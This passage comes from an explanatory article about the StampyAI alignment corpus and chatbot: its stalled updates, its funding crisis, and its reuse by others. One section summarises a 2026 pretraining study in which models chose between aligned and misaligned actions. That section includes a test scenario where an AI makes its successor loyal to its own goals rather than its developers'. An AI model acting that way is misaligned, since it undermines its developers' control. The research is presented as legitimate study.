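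The closest thing to a test of the chatbot is a set of informal notes, *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, by someone who watched recordings of visitors using it between June and August 2024. The reviewer found the replies to several sincere questions satisfactory, including one from a game programmer thinking of moving into AI safety, but didn't report checking them against the cited documents. The notes also describe replies that began "Based on the sources provided" when the program had provided none. The reviewer traced these to a bug in how the program summarised the conversation so far, and hoped a fix was in place.

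## What stalled and who used the corpus from 2024 to 2026

StampyAI last updated the public copy of the corpus about five weeks before it launched the chatbot in December 2023. Volunteers kept working on the code, but the group ran short of money and developers' time. Other people used both the copy and the code.

### The public copy and the code

In April 2025, Hugging Face still listed the dataset's last update as 16 November 2023. The file list in StampyAI's repository there dates the blogs, YouTube transcripts and AGI Safety Fundamentals readings to about August 2023. The Hugging Face copy therefore has nothing about the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024, just as version 1.0 had nothing about ChatGPT.

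A maintainer of the code confirmed on LessWrong in 2026 that the Hugging Face copy was out of date. The maintainer had hesitated to update it for unspecified reasons that now seemed silly, and admitted to being the main bottleneck. They had a blog post and another project to finish first and wouldn't promise to return to the corpus after that, but said others were welcome to clean up the code sooner.

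The code changed after the launch. In December 2023 the chatbot used an embedding model from OpenAI, but by October 2025 the README, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, included an instruction to get a key for Voyage AI, another company that sells embedding models. Each model turns text into numbers differently, so a search can't compare a question embedded by one model with chunks embedded by another. If the chatbot now uses Voyage, someone must have embedded every chunk again.

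By October 2025 the code also included the clean-up script, which removes forum posts without the required tags. A volunteer can first do a trial run, which lists the posts the script would remove but leaves the database unchanged. The README has no date for either addition. It still listed the Hugging Face copy as the most current version, almost two years after the last upload.

The scraper still didn't collect comments in 2026, which the maintainer considered a major gap. Someone would first have to write code to fetch them, and Hugging Face's table format is another obstacle.

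### The plans of December 2023

The team had said that the corpus would update automatically, but the updates didn't reach the public copy. The chatbot could still be more current, since it searches an index that the volunteers fill from their own database. One LessWrong user asked whether the chatbot was up to date, because the dataset hadn't changed and the chatbot didn't seem to cover some sites listed on AISafety.com's map of the field. These apparent gaps are weak evidence that the chatbot was out of date, as the volunteers may never have chosen those sites as sources. It remains unclear how recent the chatbot's documents are.

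A reader of AISafety.info's launch announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for an update and asked whether other tools had replaced the chatbot. Nobody replied there. The reader wanted something similar for the Unjournal, a project that publishes evaluations of research, and linked to an attempt made with NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents. A tool like this saves people from building a chatbot, but someone still has to collect the documents and keep them current.

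The team had also planned buttons for rating answers. These were already on the project's public list of open issues when a reader of AISafety.info's launch announcement asked for them. Another reader suggested having a language model search the conversation logs for complaints. It isn't clear whether the team added the buttons or tried the search. The form for reporting bad answers, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, was still online in May 2026, but the team could have kept it alongside the buttons.

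The team meant to use the ratings to test prompts, by giving some users answers written with one prompt and other users answers written with another, then comparing the ratings. It seems to have published no results from such tests. It is also unclear whether the team fixed the display of equations, which matters because the corpus has so many arXiv papers and LaTeX equations look like computer code until a program renders them.

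The team also planned a search service that would let other programs search the corpus, possibly as a plug-in for ChatGPT. At the launch, it was already trying a simpler option, a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions and documents. But this used the questions and answers from AISafety.info instead of the corpus, and the reader who shared the link said that the team's own chatbot showed its sources more accurately. In February 2026, the donation page of Stampy's AI Safety Info, the name StampyAI uses for fundraising, still listed a search function for other websites as a goal. Much of the page's wording dates from 2023, so it may not reflect the team's current plans.

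Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected text, probably never reached the public chatbot. The plan had already shrunk by the launch. In the bounty thread, *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo*, the plan was to train mainly on the alignment literature, then perhaps on Stampy's answers. By December the team was considering only the answers. In March 2026, AISafety.info's explanation of the chatbot mentioned only searching for passages and prompting a model to summarise them. The team also has less reason to train a model to imitate human-written answers now that the chatbot shows one whenever it exists.

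### Money and staff

The team's early grants paid for writing fellowships, while the developers worked on the code in their free time. The grants were about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2023 the team listed them as its income so far in AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, when it asked for donations on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects.

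Lightspeed Grants, another funder, had offered $75,000 for a further fellowship but had not accepted a larger application to pay for developers. The team had also applied to Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. On Manifund, the team said that donations would go first to more writing fellowships and that it would need a larger sum to hire developers and a chief executive.

These priorities made sense for a website whose main product was its written answers. AISafety.info had 15,000 visitors in the month before Steven Kaas, who led the writers, answered a question on the Manifund page, although he cautioned that this figure was a poor guide to the longer term. But the priorities also left the corpus dependent on whoever had spare time, which may be why a single maintainer could hold up its updates in 2026.

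By February 2026 the whole project was in trouble. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the Stampy's AI Safety Info team wrote that "Stampy is about to die". It normally spent about $12,000 a month but had cut this to $6,000 with a skeleton crew. It hoped to raise $40,000, which it said would last three or four months. That estimate holds only at the normal rate of spending, and at the reduced rate the money would last more than six months.

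The appeal had raised $375 by February and $395 by May, enough to pay the skeleton crew for about two days. The project may have had other income, since its earlier money had come from grants. The chatbot's explanatory page was online in March and the appeal was still open in May, but neither fact shows how many people were still working on the project.

The team was committed to finishing a video with Rob Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about advanced AI. With more money, the team would make the chatbot "actually useful as an epistemic rationality assistant", a tool that helps people reason well. It also wanted to make more videos, translate articles, write new ones and hold outreach events. It did not list updating the corpus, even though the chatbot depends on it.

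### Test documents for a filter

The 2022 team released the corpus partly so that people could train language models on it. In 2026, researchers studying how writing about AI affects the models trained on it used documents from the corpus to test a filter rather than for training.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that reads many descriptions of badly behaved AI becomes more likely to behave badly itself. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on ordinary web pages. For one model, they removed text about AI using a blocklist, a set of words and phrases that marks a document for removal.

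A blocklist can miss documents that discuss AI in unexpected words. To find out how often this happened, the team labelled 529 documents by hand and marked 230 of them as ones the blocklist should catch. The blocklist's recall is the share of those 230 that it catches.

The corpus supplied some of these 529 documents. Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's authors and a founder of the research lab Geodesic Research, published a labelled set that also includes ordinary web pages and LessWrong posts from a different collection. The documents from StampyAI's corpus include an Arbital page on mathematical operations, an arXiv paper on planning algorithms and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, all labelled "Unrelated". The first two are among the many documents in the corpus that aren't about alignment, even after StampyAI's selection. The label is odd for *The Precipice*, which discusses the risks of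 AI at length, but it may reflect only the book's opening pages, since the set cuts off long texts.

Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of imagined situations and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. For two of the models, the team had added synthetic documents, written by other language models, in which an AI faces such situations and behaves badly or well. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. Some test questions covered situations from the synthetic documents, and the rest came from textbooks the team had set aside. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

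| Training text | Situations in the synthetic documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results only partly support StampyAI's warning that the corpus's LessWrong posts could give a model too much doom. Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but the blocklist removed hopeful and neutral writing as well as gloomy writing. Adding bad examples made little difference on the situations those examples covered and none on the textbook questions.

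The team then trained all the models to be helpful and safe assistants, as companies do before releasing a model. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given the extra bad examples throughout its training chose the misaligned action 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only in the last tenth of the initial training, the figure rose to 42 percent. Adding the examples late is closer to training a finished model further on the corpus, although essays about risk may not have the same effect as stories written to match a test.

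The stronger finding is that good examples help. The model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned action only 9 percent of the time after assistant training. O'Brien has since said that adding positive text worked so much better than filtering that the team didn't make filtering a central recommendation. He thinks the effect is real but is unsure whether it is among the most important risks. The models in the study were small, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

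### A database built by Claude

The code found a new user in Corm, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety and had trouble finding relevant papers and datasets. Corm built a searchable database of papers and described it in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did most of the work:

1. It searched for AI safety papers and for existing lists of them, which produced about 350.
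2. Corm collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all.
3. Claude picked out about 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety, read them, and recorded a summary, subject tags, authors and year for each.

The database has close to 4,000 papers, several hundred more than these steps account for. Anyone can suggest additions, which may explain some of the difference.

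Kirchner and colleagues had also started from a list of papers, but they collected the papers it cited, which are nearly always older. Corm collected papers that cite the starting papers. Because these are nearly always newer, this method is much better at keeping a collection current. Claude also read the papers themselves, whereas the 2022 classifier had only an embedding of the title and abstract. But Corm gives no error rate for Claude's choices, so it is unknown how many of the papers belong in the collection or how many Claude wrongly rejected.

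Corm says that the database favours work connected to the starting papers and has too little from outside arXiv. When a LessWrong reader suggested adding the Transformer Circuits Thread and Distill, Corm found that the database lacked two papers from the Thread and seemed to have nothing from Distill. StampyAI's scraper covers the Transformer Circuits Thread, and the Hugging Face copy has a file for Distill.

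Another reader asked whether Claude's search had turned up the Hugging Face copy, and the maintainer explained that it was out of date. The maintainer recommended the code instead and encouraged Corm to take whatever was useful from it, perhaps by giving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a copy to consult. The maintainer also offered a messier program that could download everything a LessWrong user had written. Corm replied that the work was under way and added a note to the post saying that StampyAI's code was the starting point for including LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and blogs.
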